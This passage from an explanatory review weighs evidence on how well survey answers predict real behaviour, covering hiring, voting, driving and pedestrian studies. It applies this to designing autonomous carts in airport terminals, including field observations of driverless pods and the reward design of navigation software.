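The researchers then used both models to calculate the probability of choosing each exit in the situations from the trials. The two probabilities differed by 9.7 percentage points on average, and 85% of the differences were below 19 points. With a more complex model that lets the weights vary from person to person, the average difference was 10.1 points.

This is good agreement for such a cheap method, though slightly weaker than it sounds. The published likelihoods imply that nearly all the choices were between four exits, so each exit's probability averaged only about 25%. The comparison is also between two models, so it doesn't directly show how often the model from the drawings would have predicted the exit a runner took.

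The average also hides the cases where the trade-off matters. Suppose exit A is 10 metres away with 10 people waiting, and exit B is 15 metres away with five. Both are visible and nobody else is moving. The model based on the drawings gives a 73% chance that someone chooses B, compared with 36% for the model based on the trials. Their predictions agree for exits that are both near and empty, but a designer could probably predict those choices without a survey.

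Several features of the study limit how far its result applies to the golf cart. Participants answered face to face, about a building they had walked through minutes earlier, whereas the golf-cart participants answered online about a terminal that didn't exist. The evacuations were staged, and real danger might change people's priorities again. The runners were different people from those who saw the drawings, and the model floor was a simplified, scaled version of the real one, so some of the gap may not be hypothetical bias.

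### Citizenship votes and job applications

*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compares survey experiments with real votes. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on whether to give individual foreign residents citizenship. Each voter received a leaflet describing the applicant's age, sex, education, country of origin, language skills and integration. In these votes, country of origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands.

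In 2014, the researchers described invented applicants to 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities. Each participant judged applicants in one of five formats, which showed them one at a time or in pairs and described them in a paragraph or a table. The most accurate format showed two applicants side by side in a table. On average, its estimate of each characteristic's effect was within 2 percentage points of the effect in the real votes.

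Many of the real effects were close to zero, which makes a small average error easier to achieve. On the other hand, the survey took place more than ten years after the votes, and people had good reason to hide their prejudices. The survey probably did well mainly because the real decision was itself much like a survey. Voters read a short description of someone and ticked a box in private, which is not how people encounter a golf cart.

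Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, found much worse agreement between hypothetical and real choices. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers who were advertising apprenticeships and recorded which ones led to an invitation to an interview or assessment. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, this time telling them the applicants were invented. The 480 employers who completed the survey judged eight applicants each.

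In reality, employers invited applicants with Turkish names 7 percentage points less often than applicants with German names, but the names made no difference in the survey. The obvious explanation is that respondents wanted to look good, but the survey results were also wrong on a much less sensitive topic. Applicants who had dropped out of college did better in reality than applicants who had never gone, by a statistically insignificant 2.8 points, but did 5 points worse in the survey.

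The overall invitation rates were close, at 54% in reality and 59% in the survey. A researcher who compared only these rates would have trusted the survey and been wrong about what drove the decisions.

Forster and Neugebauer then looked separately at employers who seemed less inclined to give socially desirable answers, who spent longer on each applicant, or who said they took surveys seriously. None of these groups gave answers that matched the real discrimination more closely. So respondents to a cart survey could pass every attention check and still give answers that predict behaviour badly.

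### Drivers, and pedestrians in virtual reality

Averages can also hide how many individuals act differently from their answers. In *Hypothetical bias in Stated Choice Experiments*, Fifer, Rose and Greaves (2014) studied this by recording the driving of 148 Sydney motorists with GPS for ten weeks. For the first five weeks, people drove as usual. For the second five, each had a sum of money from which the researchers deducted charges based on how far, when and how fast they drove. Drivers could keep whatever was left.

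The survey offered each driver a choice between their current driving and two alternatives with lower charges, such as making fewer trips or speeding less. It used their own GPS records to describe their current driving. Even so, the researchers classed between one in five and one in two drivers as affected by hypothetical bias, depending on how they defined it.

That range is wide partly because bias in one person is hard to measure. Under one definition, a driver was biased if a model based on the survey gave less than a 50% chance to the driving pattern the driver actually adopted. A model with no predictive power would fail this test about half the time. People also drive less for reasons unrelated to charges, such as illness or school holidays, so some of the apparent bias is presumably noise.

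Comparing virtual with real encounters is more relevant to carts. In *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) had 18 people cross in front of a driverless car at a crosswalk on a Spanish campus and in a virtual copy of it. As in Izquierdo and colleagues' comparison of passengers with pedestrians, the car braked gently or hard, with or without a light signal.

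People were more cautious in virtual reality, the opposite of what we would expect if the lack of real danger were the main problem. Without the light, they let the virtual car come significantly closer before deciding to cross, and they tended to feel less safe. With the light, the differences in distance and perceived safety were no longer significant. In all four conditions, they spent longer watching the virtual car while they crossed, and they walked slightly slower.

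Half of the participants had never worn a virtual reality headset, so they may have been unsure of their footing or of the car's speed. The virtual car may also simply have been interesting to look at. With only 18 people, the study can't show that people behaved the same way in both settings when the light was on.

Still, a designer who tested the light only in virtual reality would have overestimated its effect. When the car braked hard, the light led people to cross earlier in virtual reality but not on the real road. The golf-cart survey similarly found that people feel safer if the cart signals before a turn, but nobody has checked whether a real signal would help as much.

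### What separates successes from failures

Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, reviewed 16 studies that compared responses to vignettes with real actions. They distinguish between predicting how often people act and predicting what makes them more or less likely to act. Where people had little to lose by acting, or social norms about the action were weak, vignette studies often identified the right causes but overestimated how often people would act. Where norms were strong and people had a lot to lose, as in hiring, the studies tended to be wrong about both the causes and the frequency.

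This explanation fits the Swiss votes reasonably well. Norms against discrimination are strong there, but voting against an applicant had almost no consequences for the voter. It fits the German employers less neatly, because the survey predicted the overall rate of invitations nearly correctly and also failed on education, where the norm is weak. With only 16 studies that differ in several ways, it is easy to find a pattern afterwards. A better test would be to classify new studies by the strength of the norms and the consequences for the person choosing before anyone knows the results.

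The studies also differ in how closely the survey task resembled the real one. Swiss voters read a description in both cases, and the people in Melbourne had at least just walked through the building. The Hungarian panel members had to imagine a tedious procedure from a short description. Resemblance isn't enough, though, because the German survey copied the real applications closely and still failed.

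The accuracy of hypothetical choices also depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Responses to the exit drawings correctly showed which features attract people and which put them off. They were much less reliable for predicting how people trade one feature against another, and misleading about how randomly people choose. The Sydney study suggests that predicting what individuals will choose is even harder.

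Moving aside for a cart takes little effort, and the norms about it are probably mild, so the golf-cart survey may be right about the direction of most preferences. For example, people would very likely prefer a real cart to stop for a child. The survey is a less reliable guide to how many walkers would step aside, or how long passengers would tolerate following them. Answers about rude or risky behaviour, such as deliberately blocking the cart, are the least trustworthy.

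### Remedies

In the review, Haghani and colleagues found 56 tests of ten kinds of remedy for hypothetical bias. Only about half compared the answers with more realistic choices. The others assumed that people overstate what they would pay, and treated a lower stated amount as an improvement. If a remedy makes no difference in such a test, it may have failed, or there may have been no bias to remove.

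#### Tying the scenario to a recent experience

The researcher starts from something the participant has just done and changes one detail, instead of inventing a situation. Train and Wilson developed a version for travel surveys, in which people report a real choice and then say whether they would still make it if their chosen option got worse or the alternatives got better. Chiu and Guevara (2019) tested this on commuters. Answers to ordinary survey questions undervalued the commuters' time, while answers based on a real trip were statistically indistinguishable from their real choices. Very few other studies have tested the method.

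Asking people hypothetical questions right after a real encounter seems the most promising remedy for carts, because many terminals already have human-driven ones. An interviewer could ask someone whom a cart has just overtaken, "Suppose it had passed half a metre closer. Would you have moved?" That person would know how fast the cart was going and how much room they had, which the sketches left out. For autonomous vehicles, the review suggests surveying people straight after a test ride and comparing their answers with those of people who haven't had one.

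#### Asking people to answer as if it were real

The most frequently tested remedy for the bias in hypothetical choices is "cheap talk", a short text shown before the questions. It explains that people often answer hypothetical questions differently from how they would act, gives some possible reasons, and asks participants to treat each scenario as real. In consumer surveys, it usually lowers the prices people say they would pay, but comparisons with real purchases are less encouraging. Chowdhury and colleagues (2011) found that it reduced the bias without removing it, and Moser and colleagues (2013) found mostly insignificant reductions.

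The text seems to work better on people who don't know the product. In the Sydney study, Fifer and colleagues also found that it had less effect on people who had already been through the charging scheme. This is mildly encouraging for surveys about autonomous carts, since most people have never encountered one.

A survey about prices can warn people that they tend to name too high a figure. But nobody knows whether people exaggerate or understate how uncomfortable they would be with a cart behind them, so a warning in either direction could bias their answers. A neutral sentence, such as "Please think about what you would really do in a busy terminal", is safer but may have little effect.

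Some researchers ask participants to swear to answer honestly. The oath made no difference to the results in three of the four choice experiments that tested it. It is unlikely to help participants who are honestly mistaken about what they would choose.

#### Certainty ratings

After each choice, participants rate how sure they are that they would really make it, often from 0 to 10. Researchers can then drop the uncertain answers or give them less weight. In Norwood's (2005) study of donations, dropping answers rated below 8 brought the hypothetical results into line with real donations. Fifer and colleagues found that people who were sure of their answers were less likely to be biased, especially if they had read the cheap-talk text or had experience of the scheme.

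There is no agreed way to use certainty ratings, and Beck, Fifer and Rose (2016) found that the wrong method can make hypothetical bias worse. Another study in the review found that the ratings can correlate with irrelevant information. Dropping uncertain people also changes the sample. In a cart survey, it could remove the nervous walkers the designer most needs to hear from.

The ratings are still worth collecting, since they take only a few seconds. If 70% of participants say they would step aside but half of those are unsure, the designer shouldn't program the cart on the assumption that people will move.

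#### Real consequences

With cheap products, researchers can promise to carry out one of each participant's choices, picked at random, so anyone who says she would pay $4 for a bag of apples may have to. This addresses the lack of cost in hypothetical choices, but few choices about vehicles work this way.

Researchers can also tell people that their answers will influence a decision, if that is true, but the evidence for this approach is mixed. In a survey about renewable energy by Zawojska and colleagues, people who believed their answers would affect policy were willing to pay more, while people who believed they might really have to pay were willing to pay less. Telling walkers that their answers will shape the cart's software might make them answer more carefully, but it might also encourage them to exaggerate.

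Researchers could run a small version of the random draw with a slow cart and a safety operator. Participants would answer the sketches, then walk down a corridor while the cart did what they had chosen in one sketch drawn at random. If a participant had said she would rather have the cart follow her than ask her to move, it would follow her for a minute, and she could then change her answer. This would be ethical only for the milder behaviours, and not for the scenario with the child.

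#### Time to think, and a little real data

In health studies, giving people a night to consider their answers has lowered the prices they state by up to about 40%. But in one study of payments for improving hygiene, by Tilley and colleagues (2016), people given more time gave answers that were further from what others later did. Extra time seems particularly unsuitable for questions about carts, because a walker has only a few seconds to react to a real one. A time limit might be more realistic, but it would also produce more careless answers.

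Researchers can also combine a large hypothetical survey with a small amount of real behaviour. They fit one model to both, using the survey to cover a range of situations and the real choices to correct the scale. In the exit study, Haghani and colleagues recommend the combined model for simulating crowds, with the level of randomness taken from the staged evacuations. A cart designer could do the same with a few dozen people and a real cart, or with records of how passers-by react to one in ordinary use. The survey might cover 40 combinations of speed, distance and crowding, and the trial only four. If walkers in the trial gave way at half the distance they had chosen on the sketches, the designer would have a first estimate of how to correct the other 36, though testing a fifth combination before relying on it would be wise.

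## Observing people around real driverless vehicles

Field observation means recording what people do around a real machine, usually without asking them anything. The people are on their way somewhere and could get hurt, and most don't know that anyone is studying them, unlike the volunteers who crossed in front of the car on the Spanish campus. Field observation therefore avoids the main weakness of answers given at a screen. But researchers can't choose who walks past or repeat an encounter with one detail changed, and they often have to guess why people did what they did.

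### Choosing a site and recording a baseline

Observers need a site where they can see many encounters clearly, but choosing for this can rule out the conditions that matter most. In *Validating a methodology for understanding pedestrian–vehicle interactions*, Madigan, Lee and Merat (2021) watched pedestrians and ordinary cars at a junction in Leeds. They avoided rush hour because they could not follow the details of an interaction between two particular individuals at that time. A designer of carts for crowded terminals would most want to know what happens during such busy periods.

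Access can also affect what researchers see. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed robots mopping the floors of a major European airport. The robots work there every day, but travellers can't tell when or where, so the researchers arranged to follow the cleaning staff. Their six hours of video therefore depend partly on where the cleaners chose to send the robots.

Before a driverless vehicle arrives, researchers should record how people use the space without it. Otherwise they can't tell whether someone walking close to a wall is avoiding the vehicle or always walks there. A second baseline, with a human driver in the same kind of vehicle, would show how much of the reaction is to the lack of a driver. Terminals with human-driven carts could provide this second baseline if researchers start filming before the driverless carts arrive.

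### Coding behaviour and checking the coders

Observers need a list of things to record. Madigan and colleagues tested theirs on 70 encounters and ended up with 113 items, such as "slowed down", "turned left" and "raised hand in front". On the street, one observer watched the pedestrian and another watched the car. Each described aloud what was happening, and they filled in the form together afterwards. Two other people later coded 50 of the same encounters from rooftop camera footage.

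The video coders and the observers on the street agreed on 82% of items, comfortably above the researchers' minimum of 70%. But this figure counts every item that both left blank, and most items were blank for most encounters. The observers on the street ticked 19.4% of the possible items and the video coders 15.5%. If both had ticked at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on

0.194 × 0.155 + 0.806 × 0.845 ≈ 71%

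of the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the most that coders could have gained over chance. Here it is roughly (0.823 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711), or 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is much less impressive than 82%.

When the two groups disagreed, the observers on the street more often recorded where people were looking and that a pedestrian had slowed down, while the video coders more often recorded that the pedestrian had kept the same pace. Madigan and colleagues suggest using people on the street to catch glances and gestures, and video to measure timing. A cart study could use both, since hesitation is probably one of the best visible signs of discomfort and one of the easiest to miss.

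### Cars with a hidden driver

Software controls how a real driverless vehicle behaves, and researchers often can't change it. A hidden driver gives them more control. In winter 2015, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues dressed a driver as a car seat for *Ghost Driver*. The costume had a wire frame, an ordinary seat cover and see-through black fabric over the face, and the driver steered with the bottom of the wheel. The car had sensors on the roof and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car".

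On three days, a coordinator told the driver by radio when to set off, so that the car would reach a crossing on the Stanford campus at the same time as a pedestrian. The driver was cautious on the first day. On the second, he approached faster, stopped later and sometimes started moving again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. The team also drove around a traffic circle to film cyclists.

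The cameras recorded 67 people, and only two clearly avoided the car by walking around it, both on the second day. Of the 30 people who agreed to an interview, 26 (87%) had thought the car was driving itself. They were forgiving of its mistakes, and one said that similar behaviour by a human driver would have provoked "a really negative reaction".

Most people on a Californian campus would walk in front of a car with no visible driver. Rothenbücher and colleagues didn't film an ordinary car for comparison, so it is unknown whether people would have crossed differently in front of one. People also took photos of the car and talked about it with friends, so some of their tolerance may have been excitement. The researchers add that the people who stopped for an interview may have been those who liked the car most.

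Researchers have used the same trick with small robots. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), two hidden operators steered robots that seemed unsure what to do, and passers-by helped 29 times in 15.5 hours. People helped 14 times in 6.5 hours at a quiet spot with about seven passers-by a minute, and 10 times in 5.5 hours on a path with four times as much foot traffic. Roughly one passer-by in 200 helped at the first place and one in 900 at the second, but the number of times people helped per hour was about the same. One person is usually enough to free a robot, so people on the busier path may have been just as willing to help.

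A hidden driver works well for studying how people react to a particular behaviour, such as restarting after a stop, but researchers have to watch the real vehicle to find out which odd behaviours its software will produce.

### The Greenwich pods

Millard-Ball had predicted that pedestrians would take more risks around driverless vehicles because they would trust the vehicles to stop. Hulse (2023), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, tested this using a 2018 trial of driverless pods along the riverside in Greenwich. Hulse surveyed local people about their expectations before the trial and compared these with observations made during it.

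In the survey, 267 people who lived or worked in the borough rated the risk of becoming a road casualty on a seven-point scale. They thought pedestrians would be at about the same risk around driverless vehicles as around ordinary traffic (the small difference wasn't statistically significant), but that passengers would be at more risk in a driverless vehicle. Hulse and colleagues' earlier British survey, which used the same kind of question, found that people thought driverless cars slightly safer to walk near, so this belief may vary between places or change over time.

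Two inconspicuously dressed researchers took turns visiting the path around lunchtime over five weeks. They had practised judging age and gender from photographs, and had independently coded the same 25 passers-by during a test run. Agreement between them (kappa) was 0.78 for age and above 0.90 for everything else. They had also recorded 200 people using the path before the pods arrived. They coded only one person from each group of passers-by and never coded children.

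The four pods were 1.7 metres wide, and their reflective windows hid the faces of the steward and passengers.

#### Crossing the pods' path

The researchers saw 66 people reach a crossing point without signals or markings while a pod was approaching. Of these, 48% crossed in front of it, 41% crossed behind it and 11% waited. So 89% didn't wait, compared with 60–65% in earlier studies of ordinary motor vehicles.

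This is less reckless than it sounds, because the people who crossed behind had stepped out while the pod was still coming and then walked around the back of it. If we count them with the people who waited, about half let the pod go first. The earlier studies also took place elsewhere, probably with faster traffic, so the difference may have little to do with the lack of a driver.

Of the 32 people who crossed in front of a pod, 53% did so when it was no more than 10 metres away. Hulse classed this as unsafe because an average adult takes about 2.6 seconds to cross the lane, and a pod travels 10.8 metres in that time. Some of these people sped up while crossing, but nobody waved or spoke to a pod.

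#### Letting the pods pass

The researchers recorded 264 encounters in which a person and a pod passed each other on a straight stretch of the path. About two thirds were head-on, in a fifth the pod came from behind, and in the rest the person overtook the pod. The path had a tall hoarding around a building site on one side and open ground by the river on the other.

| What people did | Pod met them head-on | Pod came from behind |
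|---|---|---|
| Moved right | 65% | 64% |
| Moved left | 30% | 9% |
| Didn't change path | 5% | 27% |
| *Moved towards the open ground* | 82% | 70% |
| *Moved towards the hoarding* | 14% | 3% |
| Slowed down | 25% | 44% |

When people met a pod head-on, 95% moved aside, compared with 73% when the pod was behind them. Hulse suspects the second figure is lower because some people hadn't noticed the quiet electric vehicle.

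British traffic keeps left, so people following the rules of the road would have moved left. Most (65%) moved right, but this seems to be due to the layout. The open ground was on the right for anyone walking north, and the figures suggest that roughly three quarters of the people who met a pod head-on were walking north. The open ground also explains more of the movements than a preference for the right does, since 82% of people moved towards it.

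The baseline supports this reading. Before the pods came, 54% of people walked in the middle or spread across the path, 33% kept to the open side and 13% kept near the hoarding. The pods evidently made the open side more attractive.

The number of people who moved is somewhat uncertain. TRL's *D5.5 UoG Pedestrian Interaction*, a report from the same trial, says people would "keep or move to" the open side, and seems to count both as yielding. If the 95% includes people who were already out of the way, a smaller share changed course.

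People walking alone were more likely to give way than people in groups. One young man instead deliberately stayed in front of a pod, which had to follow him slowly until he made an aggressive gesture and let it through.

#### What Greenwich leaves open

Hulse concludes that the two halves of the study fit together, because people felt no less vulnerable than usual and behaved cautiously. That is plausible, but rating a risk is different from stepping aside, and the study measured the two in different people. The ratings also don't predict the amount of yielding very well. In the earlier studies of shared spaces that Hulse reviews, walkers gave way to ordinary vehicles in roughly a third to a half of encounters. If people thought the pods were about as risky as cars, we might expect similar figures rather than 95%.

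A bigger problem is that nobody drove an ordinary vehicle along the path for comparison. Only pedestrians and cyclists had used it before, so the pods were new both as driverless vehicles and as motor vehicles. People might have moved aside just as often for a van with a driver. The researchers also couldn't systematically record what the pods did, so the pods may have slowed down for some of the people who didn't move aside.

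### Comparing Greenwich with the golf-cart survey

No one has tested the golf-cart survey's nine scenarios with a real cart. The Greenwich observations are a rough substitute. They also involved a small, slow passenger vehicle sharing space with pedestrians without lanes, but they took place in another country, outdoors and in a much less crowded setting.

| | Golf-cart survey | Greenwich |
|---|---|---|
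| Vehicle comes up behind a walker | About 80% of the walkers' answers were to move aside | 73% moved aside |
| Side the walker chose | Mostly right, towards the pylons | Mostly right, towards open ground |
| Approach from behind | The direction that worried people most | More people slowed down, but fewer moved |
| Paths cross | People felt safer if the cart stopped or slowed | About half let the pod go first |
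| Reasons | Written explanations | None recorded |

The first row is encouraging, because people said they would get out of the way and people in Greenwich did. The two figures are probably so close by chance, since the sketch had no free space beside the walker and the real path had plenty.

The traffic-rule explanation has less support. Golchoubian and colleagues concluded that people apply the rules of the road even in places without lanes, but in Greenwich the free space mattered more than the rule. In the survey also, when the cart was stuck behind a walker, people who moved right mentioned not disturbing others far more often than traffic rules.

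The survey's evidence for traffic rules is mostly about where the *cart* should go, so this doesn't refute it. Someone could want a pod to keep left and still step onto whichever side has more room. Rules may also matter more when the two sides are similar. Hulse cites a study of shared paths in Australia, where traffic also keeps left. In that study, 88% of pedestrians kept left when a cyclist came towards them, and 82% when one came from behind.

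The row about crossing is hardest to interpret. The survey's option was "Yielding to the pedestrian by stopping", so participants knew why the cart had stopped. On a real concourse, a walker sees only a stationary cart. Brown and colleagues describe earlier research, based on social media videos of self-driving cars in real traffic, in which cars stopped and it was unclear whether they were yielding. Some appeared to wait for another car and then set off just as it did. People are more likely to post videos of strange encounters than of dull ones, so the videos can't show how often this happens. But the pedestrians who walked around the car at Stanford did so on the day it kept restarting. A cart that stops may therefore feel less safe than the survey suggests, unless people can tell that it will stay stopped.

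### A lookalike cart in Sydney

The closest match to the golf cart comes from the University of Sydney. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* analyses videos from 52 drives around the campus in 2018 and 2019 by a small electric vehicle, which the paper describes as looking like a golf cart. Its sensors and labels suggested that it could drive itself, but a human drove it, in plain view, at about 7.6 km/h.

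The researchers found 304 interactions. People changed their path in 36% of them, people standing nearby made way in 13%, and people stopped to let the vehicle go first in 7%. In another 42%, people mainly stared at it. So people step aside for a slow vehicle with a driver too, which makes it harder to attribute the yielding in Greenwich to the lack of a driver.

The Sydney percentages aren't comparable with Hulse's from Greenwich, because the Sydney researchers counted only people who reacted to the vehicle, while Hulse's total also includes people who didn't. If half the people near the Sydney vehicle had ignored it, the share of everyone nearby who changed their path would be 18% rather than 36%.

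The videos also show events that would be hard to think of when drawing sketches. In 29 interactions people were looking at their phones, and most of them had to move abruptly when they noticed the vehicle. In 25, someone warned a companion. Once, a wheelchair user and two helpers blocked a narrow entrance without realising it, and the vehicle waited two and a half minutes until a passing elderly woman asked them to move.

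### Robots that people meet every day

Delivery robots now run as regular services in parts of some cities, so researchers can watch them without organising a trial. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week in each of two Seoul districts, walking alongside the robots. Companies have operated robots in the city since July 2023, and the researchers chose districts where they had been running for over a year so that the novelty would have worn off. Each district had up to five or six robots out at a time.

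People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely gave way to them. To get past people, a robot sounded a car horn or played a polite message asking them to let it through. In the busier district, people walked fast, often with a phone in hand, and many dodged the knee-high robots only at the last moment. Almost nobody there stopped to look. In the quieter district, people did stop, and some opened the lids of robots that were waiting for food.

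This is the opposite of what people wanted from the golf cart, which was for it to follow a group without asking to pass. In Seoul, people moved when asked. A golf cart weighs far more than a delivery robot, so people may resent the request from one but not the other. Cheon and Shin mainly describe a method and give no counts, so we don't know how often they mean by "rarely".

Marohn (2025), in *Navigating Shared Space*, counted how pedestrians reacted to Serve Robotics delivery robots on pavements in West Hollywood. Of 25 pedestrians, 11 veered, five slowed down or stopped, and nine (36%) did neither. In a larger sample, that last share could easily be anywhere from 20% to 55%. Marohn also reports that people reacted more on narrow pavements and when a robot came straight at them, which is believable, but each comparison rests on a handful of people. The paper describes no second observer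 and no check on the coding.

These numbers look quite different from those in Greenwich, where only 5% didn't move for a pod coming towards them. A delivery robot is small enough to share a pavement with, while a pod takes up much of a path. The pods are probably the better guide for designing a passenger cart, even though the robots are more recent and more common.

People in Brown and colleagues' videos had trouble with airport robots that didn't adjust to where others were heading, recognise who was walking with whom, or take account of what a place was for. The researchers picked out these "troubles" deliberately, so the videos can't show how often they occur. They do suggest scenarios for a future survey, such as a cart that must either go around a family or pass between a parent and child.

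### Why stepping aside isn't approval

If 95% of people move out of a pod's way, its operator still can't conclude that the public accepts it, because people move for several reasons that look the same to an observer. Hulse suggests that the people in Greenwich were uncomfortable and wanted some distance, which would fit the anxiety that some walkers described in the golf-cart survey.

People may also give way to a driverless vehicle out of politeness or because they have no choice. *Stopping Aside* (Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz, 2023) examined eight hours of video from a self-driving shuttle in the old town of Sion, Switzerland. The shuttle was 2.11 metres wide and one street on its route was only 2.4 metres wide, so anyone coming the other way had to wait at the end of the street. In slightly wider streets, people stopped with their backs to the wall and watched the shuttle pass, and the human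 operator on board often nodded or waved to thank them. One boy flattened himself against the wall with his arms out, apparently as a joke, and the passengers laughed.

People make way for a delivery van in much the same way. Mlynář and colleagues collected 35 examples because they showed this behaviour, so we can't use them to estimate how common it was, and the researchers deliberately avoided guessing what anyone was thinking. But the examples show that stepping aside can be an ordinary courtesy. The thanks also came from a human operator, and a walker who would happily make way for a smiling operator might feel differently about an empty cart that never acknowledges the gesture.

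Someone can even give way to avoid being hit while believing that the vehicle should have waited. In *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles*, Parkin, Crawford and colleagues (2023) cite a survey in which most pedestrians assumed they had priority over automated vehicles in shared space. The people in Greenwich may have thought so too.

Parkin and colleagues had 134 people rate their trust in a real automated vehicle during trials on a campus in Bristol. The pedestrians and cyclists watched from beside the road while actors crossed or cycled in front of it. Trust was higher when people saw the vehicle give way to a cyclist than when it had nobody to give way to. However, the participants only watched, so they never had to move out of the vehicle's way themselves.

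An interviewer could stop people a few metres after they encounter a cart and match their answers to the video. Three questions would be enough: "Did you notice the cart before it reached you?", "Why did you move?" and "Should it have waited for you?" If most people moved and most also say the cart should have waited, the operator has a problem that the video alone would not show. Some people won't stop, and they may be the most annoyed, so it would help to record how they behaved around the cart.

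### People who stay away

Observers can only record the people who turn up. According to the Sydney paper's review of earlier work, some residents of Sion reported staying away from the shuttle, so they couldn't appear in videos filmed from inside it. The people who did appear may have been calmer than residents as a whole.

The same thing can happen with ordinary traffic. Hulse describes a study of a shared street in Ashford, England, where pedestrians took longer routes around the edge to avoid vehicles, and 80% of those interviewed said they had felt safer before the space was shared. A researcher who counted only encounters between people and cars would have missed most of this.

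In Greenwich, only one of the 530 people observed used a mobility aid. Disabled people may have avoided the path, or perhaps few used it in winter anyway. The baseline recorded where people walked but not how many came, so it can't show which. An airport could count people in the cart's corridor and in the next one over, before and after the carts start running. If the number of wheelchair users halves in the cart's corridor and rises in the other, they are probably avoiding the cart. Researchers could then interview a few of them in the second corridor to find out why.

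### Novelty and exposure

Curiosity can make people stop and stare at a new machine, and uncertainty can make them keep clear of it. Both reactions should fade, possibly at different speeds. Hulse warns that people may start stepping out in front of driverless vehicles once they learn from experience that the vehicles always stop. Five weeks of observation in winter can't rule this out, and if it happens, Millard-Ball's prediction will have come true a few years late.

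There is little evidence on how behaviour changes over time. People in the busy Seoul district seem to have stopped noticing the robots after a year, but nobody reports what they did in the first week. In Sydney, people were still staring during a project that lasted 14 months, perhaps because the vehicle came only about once a week. Hulse also cites a street in New Zealand that planners turned into shared space. Drivers had priority in 91% of encounters beforehand, but pedestrians had it in 52% a year later and 53% the year after. Behaviour there changed a lot and then settled, but the street had changed as well as people's experience of it.

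An airport is unusual because many of the people in it are new every day. Shop staff and cleaners will get used to a cart within weeks, but a traveller may meet one for the first time in its fifth year of service. Researchers should therefore count staff and travellers separately, and repeat the count after a week, three months and a year. A combined average would hide the difference if staff begin to walk in front of the cart while travellers still jump out of its way.

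## Turning answers into rules for a machine

After the survey, Golchoubian used deep reinforcement learning to build navigation software for this kind of vehicle, described in the doctoral thesis *Human-aware Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Pedestrian-rich Unstructured Environments* (2024). The software repeatedly steers a vehicle through a simulated crowd, and each run is given a score, called the reward. Training adjusts the software to increase this reward. In a system like this, a survey finding affects how the vehicle moves only if a programmer builds it into the reward or adds it as a separate rule.

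### From the survey to the reward

One part of Golchoubian's software predicts where each pedestrian will walk and how uncertain that prediction is. Another part chooses the vehicle's movements and loses points if those movements make a collision likely over the next few moments. If a pedestrian is hard to predict, the vehicle has to allow for all the places she could end up.

The reward also encourages the vehicle to slow down during close encounters, respect personal space, and follow norms from the survey. The thesis's abstract doesn't list which of the five tentative norms are included. Slowing down matches the advice to change speed instead of steering aside. Respecting personal space is close to the advice to keep the cart's path apart from pedestrians, although no sketch in the survey varied the distance. The norm for which side to pass and overtake on is also likely to be included,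 since it is easy to turn into reward points.

The abstract mentions neither turn signals nor children. Turn signals don't need to be in the reward, because a programmer can make the lights flash before every turn. Stopping for a child is harder to program, because the vehicle first has to recognise one.

Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already put a passing side into a reward and run the result on a real vehicle, at walking speed among many pedestrians. They argued that it is hard to specify exactly how people walk around each other, but easy to specify what they shouldn't do. A simplified reward along these lines would be:

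reward = 10 for arriving − *c* × seconds taken − *k* × people passed on the wrong side

Without the last term, both sides of an empty corridor score the same, so which one the vehicle uses depends on accidents of training. With *c* = 0.05 and *k* = 0.2, passing someone on the wrong side is penalized as much as four seconds of delay, so the vehicle will break the norm whenever that saves more than four seconds.

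A programmer can also make a norm a constraint, which the machine must follow however much time it would save by breaking it. Golchoubian and colleagues cite a 2009 system by Kirby and others that made keeping to the right of a hallway a constraint. A constraint seems right for stopping near a running child, but it is probably too rigid for choosing a passing side, because the expected side may be full of people.

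In simulation, Golchoubian's system did better on both efficiency and social behaviour than earlier learning-based systems. It also beat model predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans the next few seconds of movement, even when that method took uncertainty into account. But a simulation can't show whether a cart would frighten real pedestrians. It has to score social behaviour by something a computer can measure, such as speed near people, and a vehicle that was rewarded in training for slowing down near people will naturally do well on that measure.

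So these results don't show that the vehicle behaves as people expect. An easy way to test this would be to show new participants animated replays of runs from each system, without saying which system produced them, and ask the survey's safety questions.

### Choosing the numbers

"Keep the cart's path separate" does not specify a distance. Golchoubian and colleagues point to research on how far apart people stand, which suits a human-sized robot, but they note that the right distance also depends on a vehicle's size and speed.

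The cart must follow at least as far back as the distance it needs to stop. If it reacts in half a second and then brakes gently, that distance is about 1.4 metres at walking pace and about eight metres at its top speed. People may want more room, and researchers could measure how much by having volunteers walk ahead of a cart and press a button when it feels too close. Suppose they press it at two metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. A cart that stays two metres back would make about half of them uncomfortable. To satisfy 90%, it would have to stay about three metres back. In a busy terminal, though, other people will step into a three-metre gap, and the cart will keep dropping back.

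The survey also doesn't show how people trade comfort against time. Participants rated asking a group to move about 0.6 points less safe than following it, but a programmer can't work out from that difference how many seconds of following would justify one request. Asking participants to allocate a fixed amount of delay would give a rough answer.

#### When passengers and pedestrians disagree

The obvious solution is a weighted average of the two groups' ratings, but the choice of weights can decide the result. Suppose passengers rate pushing through a crowd 4.5 and waiting 3.5, while walkers rate them 2.5 and 4.0. Waiting scores higher if walkers get more than 40% of the weight.

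Suppose that on each trip the cart carries three passengers for five minutes and passes 80 walkers, who are each near it for six seconds. Weighting everyone equally gives the walkers 96% of the total weight, so the cart should wait. Weighting people by the time they spend with the cart gives the walkers 35%, so it should push through. Both methods sound fair, and no survey can determine which is right.

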